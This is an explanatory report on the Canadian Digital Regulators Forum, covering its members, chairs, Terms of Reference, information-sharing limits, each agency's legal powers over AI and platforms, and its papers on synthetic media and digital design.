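# The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum: Its Members, How It Is Run and How New Members Join

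## What the forum is and who sits on it

The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum (CDRF) is a voluntary partnership of four federal agencies with responsibilities in the digital economy. Its members are the Competition Bureau, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) and the Copyright Board of Canada. The first three founded it in June 2023, and the Copyright Board joined in August 2024. The forum is not a regulator. No statute establishes it, and it cannot bind its members, which continue to apply their own laws.

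The heads of the agencies signed a short document, the Terms of Reference, which appears in the Competition Bureau's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum*. It describes the forum as "an informal means" for members to compare good practice, study markets and work through problems together. The work must concern digital markets or platforms and be of common interest to the members. The document does not define digital markets or platforms, so the members have wide latitude in choosing subjects. *Digital regulators forums* (Patterson, 2024), a commentary for the law firm Dentons, reports that they made artificial intelligence their priority for the first year.

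The forum is informal, which separates it from the other ways Canadian regulators cooperate. The Competition Act lets the Competition Bureau share confidential information with other authorities in certain circumstances. The Bureau also has memoranda of understanding, which are written agreements on cooperation and information sharing, with partners in Canada and abroad. *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), the Bureau's note to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists its forum membership alongside these arrangements. Membership adds no legal power. Under the forum's Terms of Reference, members may tell each other about their enforcement work only as far as their existing authority allows.

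The members say they meet because each expects to do its own job better by drawing on the others' expertise. The Competition Bureau employs behavioural scientists, and its data analysts examine the source code of websites to find schemes that set prices by algorithm. The other three members would probably not want to build similar teams of their own. The members have agreed in principle to share research, experience and training, and to encourage secondments, in which an employee of one agency works for a time at another. It is hard to tell how much they have shared so far, because the Bureau describes its specialists as a resource for its own teams.

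The forum's visible output is mostly papers and events. The publications listed in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum* include a 2025 paper on synthetic media and two from 2026, one on digital design and consumer choice and one on principles for developing and using AI. On 21 May 2026 the members held an online workshop on AI for outside stakeholders, which the CRTC had announced in *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum hosting interactive workshop* (2026). Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, was also on the programme.

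### One practice under several laws

The statutes that govern each member set its remit. Parliament defined these remits by subject, such as competition, privacy, broadcasting and copyright, but a single practice by an online business can raise questions under several statutes.

Synthetic media are a good example. These are artificially generated images, video, text and audio, including deepfakes, which imitate real people. Suppose a seller runs a social media advertisement in which a deepfake of a well-known person recommends a product. To make a convincing likeness, the seller needs images or recordings of that person. These are personal information, so federal private-sector privacy law applies, and the OPC oversees compliance with it. If the advertisement misleads buyers, it may also violate the deceptive marketing provisions of the Competition Act, which the Bureau enforces. If the seller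 emails the advertisement, Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL) may apply as well. The Bureau, the CRTC and the OPC share responsibility for enforcing that law.

The other questions arise when people use the same technology honestly. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's news release *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum publishes paper on synthetic media* (2025), the CRTC's part of the paper concerns film, television and audio producers. Synthetic media may lower their costs, but the CRTC wants openness about its use. The Copyright Board's part covers who, if anyone, is the author of generated content and what creators should be paid for fairness. Patterson reports that the heads of both agencies had already told a conference in 2024 that they expected such questions. Vicky Eatrides of the CRTC expected AI-generated content to come up in consultations on what counts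 as Canadian content under the Broadcasting Act, and Drew Olsen of the Copyright Board expected the Board to have to put a value on content made with AI.

Privacy and competition law bear directly on the fake advertisement, while most of the CRTC's interest and all of the Copyright Board's concern the wider use of the technology. The four agencies' answers can still conflict. The Bureau has looked at labels as a way to help consumers recognize synthetic content, and the CRTC wants transparency for the sake of the creative industries. A platform hoping to design one label for both purposes would want the two regulators to talk to each other first.

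The forum offers little beyond discussion. Soon after its launch, Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne told a House of Commons committee that its members could not collaborate in investigations. He could work on a case with the Federal Trade Commission in the United States but not with a counterpart in Canada, and called this "a gap that would be easily fixed", according to the record on openparliament.ca. By his account, the forum could help the Bureau and the OPC understand each other's view of deepfakes, but it did not let them jointly investigate the seller.

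### Where the idea came from

The Canadian forum follows a British model, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom set up in 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority joined later. Australia, Ireland and the Netherlands also have such forums. Cramer's *Collaborative Oversight* treats all these forums, including Canada's, as examples of a governance innovation that the UK started, and describes them as bringing together competition, privacy and communications regulators. The Canadian forum's three founders fit this description, but a copyright tribunal does not.

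In June 2022, Konrad von Finckenstein and Elizabeth Denham (2022) publicly called for Canada to follow. They wrote their memo, *Canada Needs Coherent Digital Regulation (II)*, for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank. Von Finckenstein had been chairman of the CRTC and Commissioner of Competition. Denham had been Assistant Privacy Commissioner of Canada and then the UK's Information Commissioner, the head of one of the DRCF's member agencies. The three Canadian agencies where they had held these posts founded the Canadian forum a year later.

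Von Finckenstein and Denham addressed the memo to "Canada's Digital Regulators" and named four: the OPC, the CRTC, the Competition Bureau and the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, who supervises banks and insurers. All four already had memoranda of understanding with one another or with other partners, but von Finckenstein and Denham thought they lacked a place to settle on a common approach. An agreement between two agencies allows them to exchange data, but it does not give a whole group of regulators a shared work plan. The DRCF had such a plan, which its heads met every quarter to agree on. At the time, it covered subjects such as algorithms, digital advertising, encryption and children's safety online.

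Von Finckenstein and Denham argued in the memo that copying the DRCF would help both regulators and businesses. Staff on secondment would learn how other agencies think, the agencies would be less likely to work at cross-purposes, and companies would face more consistent and predictable rules. The two expected "political roadblocks" but thought the gains far outweighed the effort. They left the legal form open, asking only for "some sort of official assembly or council". They gave little evidence of results. The DRCF was two years old, and the memo cites the support it had attracted but no case that it had improved.

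The heads of the Bureau, the CRTC and the OPC established the Canadian forum on 8 June 2023. They announced it the next day in the Competition Bureau's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum established to better serve Canadians* (2023), which gives AI and data portability as examples of subjects they would take up. Data portability is consumers' ability to move their personal data from one service provider to another. It concerns the OPC because the data are personal, and the Bureau because customers who can take their data with them can switch to a competitor more easily.

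The three agencies needed no new law to begin meeting, and they did so when Parliament was already paying attention to emerging technology. Members of Parliament had just formed a caucus on the subject after criticism that the government was reacting too slowly, as BetaKit's *Pick up the pace* reported. Bill C-27, which included what would have been Canada's first law on high-impact AI systems, was before the House.

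It is uncertain whether the 2022 memo prompted the agencies to set up the forum. Their announcement does not mention the memo or the DRCF, and the forum's membership differs from the memo's list. The financial supervisor was not a founding member and has not joined since. The agencies gave no reason in the announcement for its absence. The memo is not quite consistent about when financial regulators would join. Von Finckenstein and Denham count the Superintendent among Canada's four digital regulators, but later give financial regulators as an example of members that might join as a forum grew. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority joined after the original three members. The first new member of Canada's forum was the Copyright Board.

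### The members and their heads

The table gives the four members, the date each joined and the person who leads it as of December 2026.

| Member | What it does | Joined | Present head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition Bureau | Enforces the Competition Act, including its rules on deceptive marketing | 8 June 2023 | Jeanne Pratt, Interim Commissioner of Competition |
| CRTC | Regulates broadcasting and telecommunications | 8 June 2023 | Vicky Eatrides, Chairperson and Chief Executive Officer |
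| OPC | Oversees compliance with federal privacy law | 8 June 2023 | Philippe Dufresne, Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
| Copyright Board | Sets tariffs for the use of collectively managed copyrights | August 2024 | Luc Martineau, Chair; Drew Olsen, Vice-Chair and Chief Executive Officer, represents the Board on the forum |

The Competition Bureau is a law enforcement agency, the Privacy Commissioner is an Agent of Parliament, and the CRTC and the Copyright Board are administrative tribunals. These differences affect how their heads can use what they learn from one another. According to the Competition Bureau's description of the members, the CRTC decides telecommunications and broadcasting matters on the public record of its hearings. A conversation at a forum meeting may improve Eatrides's understanding of privacy law, but it cannot replace evidence on that record.

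The Competition Bureau is the only member whose head has changed since the forum was founded. Matthew Boswell, Commissioner since 2018 and one of the forum's three founders, left for personal reasons on 17 December 2025, although his term ran to February 2026. Jeanne Pratt, then the Senior Deputy Commissioner responsible for mergers and monopolistic practices, took over the next day. The Bureau's *Statement from the Commissioner of Competition* (2025) explains the arrangement. The Governor in Council, which is the Governor General acting on the advice of Cabinet, appoints the Commissioner. While the office is vacant, a deputy may exercise all its powers, and a Cabinet order sets which deputy is first in line.

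Pratt can therefore act for the Bureau in the forum as fully as Boswell could. The Bureau called Pratt "acting" Commissioner at first. "Interim" is now the usual title, though the Bureau's organizational chart uses both. Pratt was still interim Commissioner on 30 November 2026, almost a year after Boswell's departure, according to CP24's *Competition Bureau says Canadians concerned about complex grocery pricing practices* (2026). The Terms of Reference still name Boswell for the Bureau because Boswell was Commissioner when the four agencies signed the present version.

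The other two founders remain in office. Eatrides, who also took over the forum's rotating chair in spring 2025, spoke as head of the CRTC on 19 October 2026 about competitors' access to telecommunications networks (Legree, *Market response to wholesale network access has been 'encouraging'*, 2026). Dufresne appeared before a House of Commons committee as Privacy Commissioner on 23 November to discuss personalized algorithmic pricing, in which a business uses personal information to tailor the price it offers to a person or group. Dufresne announced a consultation on the practice, with guidance to follow in the new year (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information*, 2026).

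One week later the Bureau published what it had heard from nearly 200 businesses, organizations and consumers about the food supply chain. CP24 reported that personalized pricing was among their concerns. The Bureau plans to issue recommendations in spring 2027. Two forum members are therefore working on personalized pricing at the same time, one looking at consent and the other at competition, but neither presented its work as a forum project.

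The Copyright Board is the only member that sends someone other than its most senior officer. At the CRTC, one person is both chairperson and chief executive. The Copyright Board of Canada's *Board Members* shows that the Board divides those roles. Luc Martineau, a retired Federal Court judge, has been Chair since October 2020. Olsen is Vice-Chair and Chief Executive Officer, signed the Terms of Reference for the Board and represented it on the panel at the May 2026 workshop.

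The Terms of Reference do not explain the choice, but it may reflect the forum's work. Its leaders approve workplans, compare research and arrange for their staff to work together, which are tasks for the person who runs an agency from day to day. At the Copyright Board, that person is the chief executive. Olsen's career also suits the forum's mix of subjects. Olsen joined the Board in August 2024, the month it became a member of the forum. Before that, Olsen led the review of the Broadcasting Act that resulted in the Online Streaming Act of 2023, was responsible for the 2012 modernization of the Copyright Act and held positions at the CRTC. Olsen's five-year term runs to August 2029. Martineau's two-year second term began in 2025, so the Board is likely to need a decision about its Chair well before it needs a new representative on the forum.

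## How the forum is run: chair, secretariat, meetings and limits of authority

The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum has no permanent staff, so the four agencies run it with their own people. Its *Terms of Reference* divide the work among the Member Heads (who lead the agencies), a chair from among them, a secretariat and a Core Working Group.

Most of the work starts in the Core Working Group, which consists of senior officials and other employees from each agency and aims to meet every quarter. Its members share developments in their fields, ask for help and advance agreed projects. They also recommend priorities and workplans to the Member Heads, who meet once or twice per fiscal year to confirm them. In both 2024 and 2025, the heads held planning meetings close to 1 April, when the federal fiscal year begins.

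The chair sets the forum's priorities, agendas and deadlines in consultation with the other members, and presides when the heads meet. The chair must get the members' agreement to whatever the forum does, including inviting an outside speaker, and has no casting vote if they disagree. All members must agree to choose a chair, admit a new member or change the Terms of Reference. The chair can act alone only to call an extra meeting, which the secretariat can also do.

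One employee of the chair's agency serves as the secretariat, organizing meetings and circulating documents. Each member names a contact person for the secretariat. When another agency takes over as chair, it also takes over the secretariat.

### Who has chaired the forum

The chair is supposed to change every year. Three people have held it so far.

| Forum year | Chair | Period | Main activities |
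|---|---|---|---|
| Year One | Matthew Boswell, Competition Bureau | June 2023 to May 2024 | Speaker series on AI for staff; joining an international network of similar forums |
| Year Two | Philippe Dufresne, OPC | May 2024 to spring 2025 | Admission of the Copyright Board; work on synthetic media |
| Year Three | Vicky Eatrides, CRTC | From spring 2025 | Workshop on AI for stakeholders; articles on digital markets |

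A fourth chair was due in spring 2026, but the members do not appear to have announced one. In June 2026 the Competition Bureau's page on the forum still listed Eatrides as the most recent chair. The CRTC had issued the invitation to the May workshop, which suggests that it was still acting as the secretariat. Eatrides may have stayed on, or another member's head may have taken over without an announcement. The members have been slow to report a handover before, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported the spring 2025 one in a news release dated 18 September.

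The chair does not rotate in a fixed order, and the heads must agree unanimously on each new one. The Copyright Board is the only member that has not chaired the forum, which makes Drew Olsen an obvious candidate, but the Board has no right to go next and the heads could equally return to the Bureau. No rule covers a year in which the heads fail to agree, though presumably the sitting chair would carry on.

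### The yearly cycle in practice

In the first year, the members mostly educated their own staff. Employees of the three founding agencies described the work at a 2024 symposium of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which reported their remarks. The agencies' two priorities were closer relations with each other and a shared understanding of AI. To reach that understanding, they wanted to agree on a definition of AI, make colleagues aware of the complications it could bring to their work, and brainstorm principles for regulating it.

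The main activity was an eight-part series of talks for employees of all three agencies. The speakers were academics and industry experts, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum marks successful first year* (2024). The members also took part in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group's online sessions on competition in digital markets. They counted the talks among their main accomplishments, but it is hard to tell how much effect the talks had. Grace Angkasa, a senior analyst at the CRTC, told the symposium afterwards that it was "still a bit unclear" how far generative AI would affect the agencies' sectors.

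David Stenton, an analyst at the OPC, told the symposium that the top priority for Year Two was to pick one topic within AI and issue a joint policy recommendation on it. The forum would also look for other issues that cut across the agencies' remits, perhaps by mapping what each agency was doing. The forum chose synthetic media as its AI topic. By the OPC's description, however, each agency discusses the subject under its own mandate in the resulting paper, which is less than a joint recommendation.

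The forum published a review of each of its first two years, with plans for the next. The first came out on 21 May 2024, soon after Boswell handed over to Dufresne. The second came out with the synthetic media paper in September 2025, several months into Year Three, and set out plans for a stakeholder workshop and a series of articles.

The organizers scheduled three and a half hours for the online workshop in May 2026. The CRTC sought active participants and asked them to discuss how AI was affecting their fields, what might change over the next five years, and where they saw room to collaborate. The programme included a panel of representatives from all four agencies. Lexpert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum workshop will feature regulatory perspectives on AI* names two other presenters, Scott Hutton, a vice-president of the CRTC, and Claire Woodside, acting director at Policy Horizons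 Canada.

The Wire Report's account of the panel, *'We don't regulate AI'* (2026), takes its title from a remark it attributes to Eatrides. It reported that the regulators expected AI to become a common theme in their work, but that no one was quite certain how best to handle it. The uncertainty Angkasa had described two years earlier had evidently persisted. It comes partly from the law, since none of the four agencies administers a statute on AI as such. Each can therefore deal with the technology only where it touches competition, privacy, communications or copyright.

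The organizers promised a public report and videos, which people who had not registered could also watch. In late August 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's list of forum publications included neither, though the videos may be on the event's own page. The list also had no review of Year Three. The Terms of Reference do not oblige the members to publish anything, but outsiders depend on the reviews to find out whether the forum did what it had planned.

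### The international network

The forum joined the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation (INDRC) in its first year. Both began in June 2023. The network, led by the UK's DRCF, connects the forum with its four foreign counterparts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation* lists two objectives for the network: discussing how different digital rules fit together, and learning how other countries get their regulators to cooperate.

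The network has no enforcement role, and its output is small. Cramer considers a workshop held with the OECD on 8 November 2024 its clearest product. The workshop had four sessions, with panellists from governments, universities, law firms and some companies. The organizers published an agenda but no recording. During Year Two, Dufresne spoke at a joint event of the network and the OECD, probably this workshop, about synthetic media and deceptive design patterns (website and app layouts that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make).

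The network is probably most useful to Canada as a way to compare its forum with the four foreign ones. Those forums are all older, and their members have already had to work out how to share staff and information.

### What the forum cannot do

The forum cannot bind its members, and it gives them no formal advice or direction. For example, if the Core Working Group concluded that all four members should support the same label for synthetic content, the Bureau could ignore that conclusion without breaking any commitment. The CRTC could not cite it as a reason to skip its own hearing.

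The forum's lack of authority over its members also protects them. In Canadian law, a tribunal or official who holds a statutory power generally has to exercise it independently. If the forum could instruct its members, a company that lost a case before the CRTC might argue that another agency had really made the decision. The Terms of Reference do not give this as the reason for limiting the forum's authority, but they do say that members "remain individually accountable" for their mandates.

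Patterson sees some tension between each regulator's duty to make its own decisions and the forum's purpose of having them work more closely together, which may lead them to influence one another's enforcement. In 2024 Patterson thought it was too early to say whether this would happen. The record published since then does not show whether it has, because such influence would mostly take place in conversations between officials and the forum publishes no minutes.

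### What members may tell each other

Much of what members share is routine. Under the Terms of Reference, they may exchange proposals, news of upcoming initiatives, research, market analysis and the non-confidential submissions they receive in consultations, none of which needs special legal permission to share.

Information about enforcement is more sensitive because it may include a company's trade secrets or the personal information of people who complained. Members may share it "within their existing authorities and where appropriate", to make each other aware of their work and encourage cooperation. An official can therefore tell another agency about a case only if their own agency's statute permits it.

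CASL, the anti-spam law, does give such permission. According to Patterson's summary, section 57 requires the CRTC, the Commissioner of Competition and the Privacy Commissioner to consult one another and coordinate their work. Section 58 lets them disclose information to each other if it relates to the recipient's own duties, and section 59 restricts its use to purposes connected with CASL. A CRTC enforcement official told members of Parliament that this sharing was "very prescribed" but had been very effective, according to openparliament.ca.

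The three agencies worked out the details in a memorandum of understanding that their heads signed in the autumn of 2013, almost ten years before they founded the forum. The text appears in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *CASL memorandum of understanding* (2014). A case under it goes roughly as follows:

1. An agency that opens an investigation notifies the other two if the case may affect their interests under CASL. It describes the conduct and the provisions at issue.
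2. If more than one agency could act on the same conduct, each decides independently whether joint or parallel enforcement is appropriate. They then try to coordinate.
3. An agency that receives information solely from another keeps it confidential as far as the law allows. It needs written consent to use the information for anything other than the enforcement activities that the memorandum covers.
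4. If the Commissioner of Competition decides to pursue the case under criminal provisions, the Commissioner tells the other two and all sharing on that case stops.

The memorandum does not explain why the exchange stops. The purpose is probably to keep regulatory and criminal investigations apart, because Canadian courts limit how far investigators can use regulatory powers, such as the power to demand documents, to build a criminal case.

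Like the Terms of Reference, the memorandum is not legally binding, and an agency may withdraw from it on 30 days' notice. Its authority comes from the underlying statute, which is why the three agencies can consider joint enforcement against spam even though, as Dufresne told a parliamentary committee, the forum's members could not collaborate in investigations.

The deepfake advertisement from the previous section shows how narrow the permission is. The memorandum covers the Bureau's investigations of deceptive marketing by electronic means, which would include a misleading online advertisement. On privacy, it covers only the automated harvesting of electronic addresses and the collection of personal information through unlawful access to a computer. If the seller made the likeness from photographs that anyone could download, the OPC's investigation of that use would fall outside the memorandum.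 The Bureau and the OPC would then need another legal basis to exchange their evidence about the same advertisement.

Under the Terms of Reference, CASL cases stay under the 2014 memorandum instead of coming to the forum. The reason is not stated, but moving them would gain the agencies little. The memorandum already has confidentiality rules, which the forum lacks, and it commits officials to meet at least quarterly, whereas the Core Working Group only aims to. The Copyright Board would also be a difficulty because it has no role in enforcing CASL and the disclosure rules do not cover it. Cramer regards the lack of a memorandum among all four members as a weakness of the forum.

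### One employee or a permanent staff

Von Finckenstein and Denham reported in 2022 that the British forum, the DRCF, had hired a chief executive, who answered to the heads of the member agencies, and that each agency had seconded employees to it. These employees formed working groups, did research and organized conferences. The agency heads met every quarter, at least twice as often as the heads of the Canadian agencies plan to meet.

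As a result, somebody other than a regulator can speak for the DRCF. At a British Library event in 2023, the DRCF's chief executive, Kate Jones, introduced its work and then joined a panel with officials from all four member agencies (DRCF, 2023). In June 2026 the DRCF cohosted a breakfast in Parliament with a cross-party group on AI. DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026) mentions senior representatives of the DRCF itself as well as of its members. In Canada, the agency heads usually present the forum's work in addition to running their own agencies.

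The benefits and drawbacks of Canada's lighter arrangement largely have to be inferred. It is cheap, and the agencies could start without recruiting anyone. The secretariat works in the same agency as the chair, so the two can settle small matters quickly. Rotation keeps any one agency from controlling the agenda for long, which probably matters to a small member such as the Copyright Board. A permanent chief executive might in time develop priorities that the four agencies did not share.

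Continuity suffers at each handover, because a new employee has to learn the job and take over projects that someone else began. The Core Working Group and the contact people in each agency reduce this disruption, because they can stay in place when the chair moves. One person can also do only a limited amount of work, and the Terms of Reference do not specify whether the job is full-time. Too few staff could explain why the Year Two review was late and the Year Three review is missing, but so could slow approvals in the four agencies.

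For the forums' international work, Cramer has proposed a compromise between the two models. A seconded team would move from one chairing agency to the next, because an agency without enough international staff might otherwise be unable to take its turn as chair. The Canadian members could do the same with their secretariat and keep one or two experienced people in the job when the chair changes. They would probably have to amend the Terms of Reference first, since the secretariat must be an employee of the chair's agency, and all four members would have to consent to the amendment.

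## What each regulator's legal powers bring to work on AI and platforms

The forum gives its members no new powers, so any binding action on AI or an online platform must come from one of the four agencies under its own statutes. The agencies differ most in who makes the final decision. The CRTC and the Copyright Board are tribunals, which hear from the parties and decide matters themselves. The Competition Bureau is a law enforcement agency that investigates a company and then asks the Competition Tribunal or a court for an order. The Privacy Commissioner is an Agent of Parliament, an officer who reports to Parliament rather than a minister, and in most cases can only investigate and recommend.

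### The CRTC

The CRTC both makes rules for whole industries and decides individual cases. Under the Broadcasting Act, it licenses television and radio stations and sets conditions on how they operate. Broadcaster Magazine notes that the CRTC has the powers of a superior court to obtain evidence and enforce its decisions. It can also impose penalties of up to $10 million on a company for a first violation of the Act and up to $15 million for later ones.

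The Online Streaming Act of 2023 extended the Broadcasting Act to online services such as Netflix and Spotify. These services do not need a licence, but the CRTC can order them to support Canadian programming. In June 2024 it ordered the larger ones to pay 5% of their Canadian revenues towards Canadian content, and several challenged the order in court. The CRTC has less authority over social media because Parliament left most of what users upload outside the Act. It generally cannot regulate a video somebody posts on YouTube, whether or not they made it with AI.

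The Telecommunications Act covers the companies that carry phone calls and internet traffic. The CRTC can regulate their prices and make them open their networks to competitors. Carriers may not control the content they carry unless the CRTC approves. A federal draft in the Foreign Interference Commission's *Fake News* (2024) contrasts them with broadcasters, who are responsible for the programs they air. For example, a television station would be responsible for showing a misleading deepfake, but an internet provider delivering the same deepfake would normally have no right to block it.

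Under the Online News Act, also from 2023, the CRTC oversees bargaining between the largest platforms and news publishers over payment for news. The CRTC cannot make a platform carry news, and Meta avoided having to bargain by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023. The Act covers services that reproduce news or help people reach it, but it is unclear whether that includes a chatbot that summarizes the news in its own words.

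### The Competition Bureau

The Competition Act covers mergers, cartels, abuse of a dominant position and deceptive marketing. The Competition Bureau can get court orders that compel companies to hand over documents, but it cannot impose penalties itself. For example, it took the cinema chain Cineplex to the Competition Tribunal over the way it added an online booking fee to its advertised ticket prices. The Tribunal ordered Cineplex to pay nearly $39 million, which the Bureau describes as a record. The Act also makes it a crime to mislead the public knowingly or recklessly. Federal prosecutors, not the Bureau, take those cases to court.

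Privacy can form part of a competition case because amendments since 2022 have added privacy, quality and consumer choice to the factors for judging a merger or a dominant company's conduct. If two messaging services that competed on privacy wanted to merge, the Bureau could argue that users would end up with weaker protection, but it could not act against either service merely for handling data badly.

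The Competition Bureau can act if a company misleads people about how it handles their data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) has pointed to the Bureau's investigation of Facebook as an example of how the two agencies' mandates overlap. In the Bureau's view, Facebook had misled Canadians about how well it protected their information, and in 2020 the company agreed to pay a $9 million penalty. The OPC had also investigated Facebook, but it had to apply to the Federal Court because it could not impose anything itself.

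The Competition Bureau cannot set general rules for AI. It also does not enforce consumer protection legislation as such, and much of that legislation is provincial. Its discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and competition* explores how AI might affect competition but makes no recommendations.

### The Office of the Privacy Commissioner

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) oversees compliance with two statutes, according to its *Consolidated issue sheets for a general information session (ETHI)* (2025). The Privacy Act governs how federal institutions handle personal information. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) does the same for businesses, although Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have their own laws that largely replace it within their borders.

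PIPEDA requires a business to have consent to use personal information and a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. It applies only to commercial activity, and it exempts information that an organization uses solely for journalistic, artistic or literary purposes. The OPC can compel evidence, publish its findings and sign compliance agreements with companies. To get a binding order, the OPC or the person who complained must go to the Federal Court, which can also award damages.

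A recent case shows both the reach of the law and the weakness of the OPC's powers under it. In late December 2025 people began using Grok, the chatbot that xAI develops and that the social network X offers to its users, to make sexualized deepfakes of real people. The OPC investigated both companies and published its conclusions in June. Two of them, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), matter for AI more generally:

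- A deepfake of a real person is that person's personal information, even if what it depicts never happened, because it appears to be about them.
- The company that offers the tool is accountable for what the tool generates. xAI and X Corp. argued that users decide what to make and bear the main responsibility for it. The OPC answered that the companies had developed the tool, hosted it and made it available as part of a business.

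The OPC found that the companies broke the law but could only make recommendations. According to Mondaq, it recommended that xAI suspend the image generator until the company could demonstrate its safeguards, and the companies refused. They did agree to improve how they assess privacy risks and to report regularly on whether their safeguards work. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, Dufresne (2026) welcomed these commitments but renewed a call for the power to issue binding orders and monetary penalties. The government has since proposed moving the oversight of businesses to a new digital regulator, described in Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* (2026).

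Persuasion has had some success elsewhere. LinkedIn paused the training of its AI models on Canadian members' data in November 2024 and held talks with the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), which never opened a formal investigation. When LinkedIn resumed a year later, it notified members directly and let them opt out. This account comes from the OPC's *Issue sheets on the Study of challenges posed by AI* (2026), briefing notes for an appearance before Parliament.

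The same notes describe a difficulty in the public sector where, again, the OPC can only recommend changes to how an institution uses AI. In November 2025 the government published a register of 402 AI systems in federal institutions. A review the next month suggested that at least 10 to 15 of them probably involved personal information and were unknown to the OPC.

### The Copyright Board

The Copyright Board has the narrowest remit. Under the Copyright Act it decides what people pay to use copyrighted works, in three situations:

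1. A collective society, which licenses works on behalf of many owners, proposes a tariff. The Board approves a fair one after hearing objections.
2. A collective society and a user cannot agree on royalties or terms, and one of them asks the Board to settle the case.
3. Somebody wants to use a published work but cannot find the copyright owner. The Board can grant a licence if the person has made a reasonable effort to look.

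These decisions have legal force, but a tariff does not bind a user who declines the licence. The Supreme Court of Canada held this in 2021, in a case between York University and the collective society Access Copyright. The collective's remaining option is to have the owners sue for infringement, and the courts, not the Board, decide those claims.

The Board is also very small. The Copyright Board of Canada's *2025–26 Departmental Plan* (2025) provides for 26 employees and $4.7 million in spending. It lists data-driven research and the valuation of content as subjects the Board hopes to learn about from the forum's other members.

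The Board's statute leaves the main questions about AI open. The Government of Canada's *Consultation on copyright in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2025) lists three of them: whether developers may train systems on copyrighted works, who owns what the systems generate, and who is liable if that output infringes copyright. If a collective society proposed a tariff for AI training, the Board might have to answer the first question itself, and a court could then review its answer. Parliament could settle the matter, but there is little sign of that yet. Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’* (2026) reported that the 50-page national AI strategy of June 2026 does not contain the word "copyright".

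### The synthetic media paper

The members published *Synthetic media in the digital landscape*, their most substantial joint work on AI so far, on 18 September 2025. It begins with background the members share. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum released paper on synthetic media in digital landscape* (2025), the paper covers the European Union's AI Act, initiatives in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Canada's voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI.

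By the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's account, the paper then looks at the benefits and drawbacks of synthetic media under each member's mandate:

- **CRTC:** Synthetic media may make content more accessible as well as cheaper to produce, but the CRTC wants transparency about their use.
- **Competition Bureau:** Besides the rules on deceptive marketing and spam, the Bureau sets out three considerations for developing labels, because consumers find it increasingly hard to recognize synthetic content.
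- **Copyright Board:** Besides authorship and fair payment, the Board reviews how governments in Canada and abroad have responded.
- **OPC:** Developers need large amounts of information to imitate a face, the timbre and inflection of a voice, or an author's style. Both this material and the resulting content may be personal information. Using someone's personal information without consent to generate nude or sexually intimate images of them is a "no-go zone".

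The considerations on labels come closest to the joint policy recommendation that the forum's staff had hoped for in 2024, but they are the Bureau's alone. Readers could still take the paper for a joint warning. *Federal regulators warn of privacy, copyright risks from AI-generated media* (Singh, 2025) reported that "Canadian regulators" were worried about disinformation, privacy and copyright, although these concerns belong largely to different agencies.

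The British forum, the DRCF, instead explored the subject on behalf of all its members. Its paper *The future of synthetic media* considers how the technology might develop over three to five years and what that could mean for regulation. The DRCF settled on a definition of synthetic media but not of deepfakes.

The Canadian forum defined deepfakes as synthetic media "digitally altered or generated by AI, to depict real or fictional people or things", and the OPC quoted this definition in its Grok findings. Because the definition includes fictional people, who have no privacy rights, the OPC still had to explain under PIPEDA why a deepfake of a real person counts as personal information.

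The paper reads as four views with a shared introduction and vocabulary. The members may not have been comfortable publishing more than that. The CRTC and the Copyright Board may have to rule on AI-generated content, and a firm joint position could make them seem to have prejudged a case. The OPC has more freedom because advising Parliament is part of its job, and it regularly recommends changes to the law in its own name.

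### The two papers of 2026

*Digital Design to Support Informed Consumer Choices* deals with how the design of websites and apps affects the choices consumers make. *Designing for Privacy*, a set of presentation slides, credits it to two members, the OPC and the Competition Bureau. It also calls the work an article, so it is probably part of the series of articles on digital markets that the forum had planned for its third year.

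Both agencies had already worked on the subject. The Bureau has started a project to help its employees deal with designs that harm competition by influencing consumers' decisions. In November 2024 the OPC and its provincial and territorial counterparts called on organizations to avoid designs that push people into giving up their privacy. Gowling WLG's *Deceptive design patterns in Canada* describes how several laws overlap in this area. A countdown clock that falsely suggests an offer is about to end may be deceptive marketing. A sign-up page that hides the option to refuse data sharing may fail to get valid consent under PIPEDA. If the page also signs people up for promotional emails without their agreement, the CRTC may be able to act under CASL. Provincial consumer protection law can also apply.

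*Canadian Regulatory Perspectives on Principles Informing the Development and Use of AI* appears on the Competition Bureau's list of forum publications without named authors or a summary. It probably came out after 11 May 2026, because it is listed above a workshop announcement from that day and the list seems to run from newest to oldest. The members were already planning to brainstorm such principles in the forum's first year, according to the IAPP's *Staff of Canada's Digital Regulators Forum share insights from year one*. The paper's title suggests perspectives on principles, which is more modest than a set of principles that the four agencies would apply.

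Nothing the forum does binds its members, and a company that ignored either paper would break no rule. The Bureau told the OECD that members publish such papers to make the public more aware of digital market issues. Companies might also learn from them what the agencies are likely to look at next.

### An advertisement with a cloned singer

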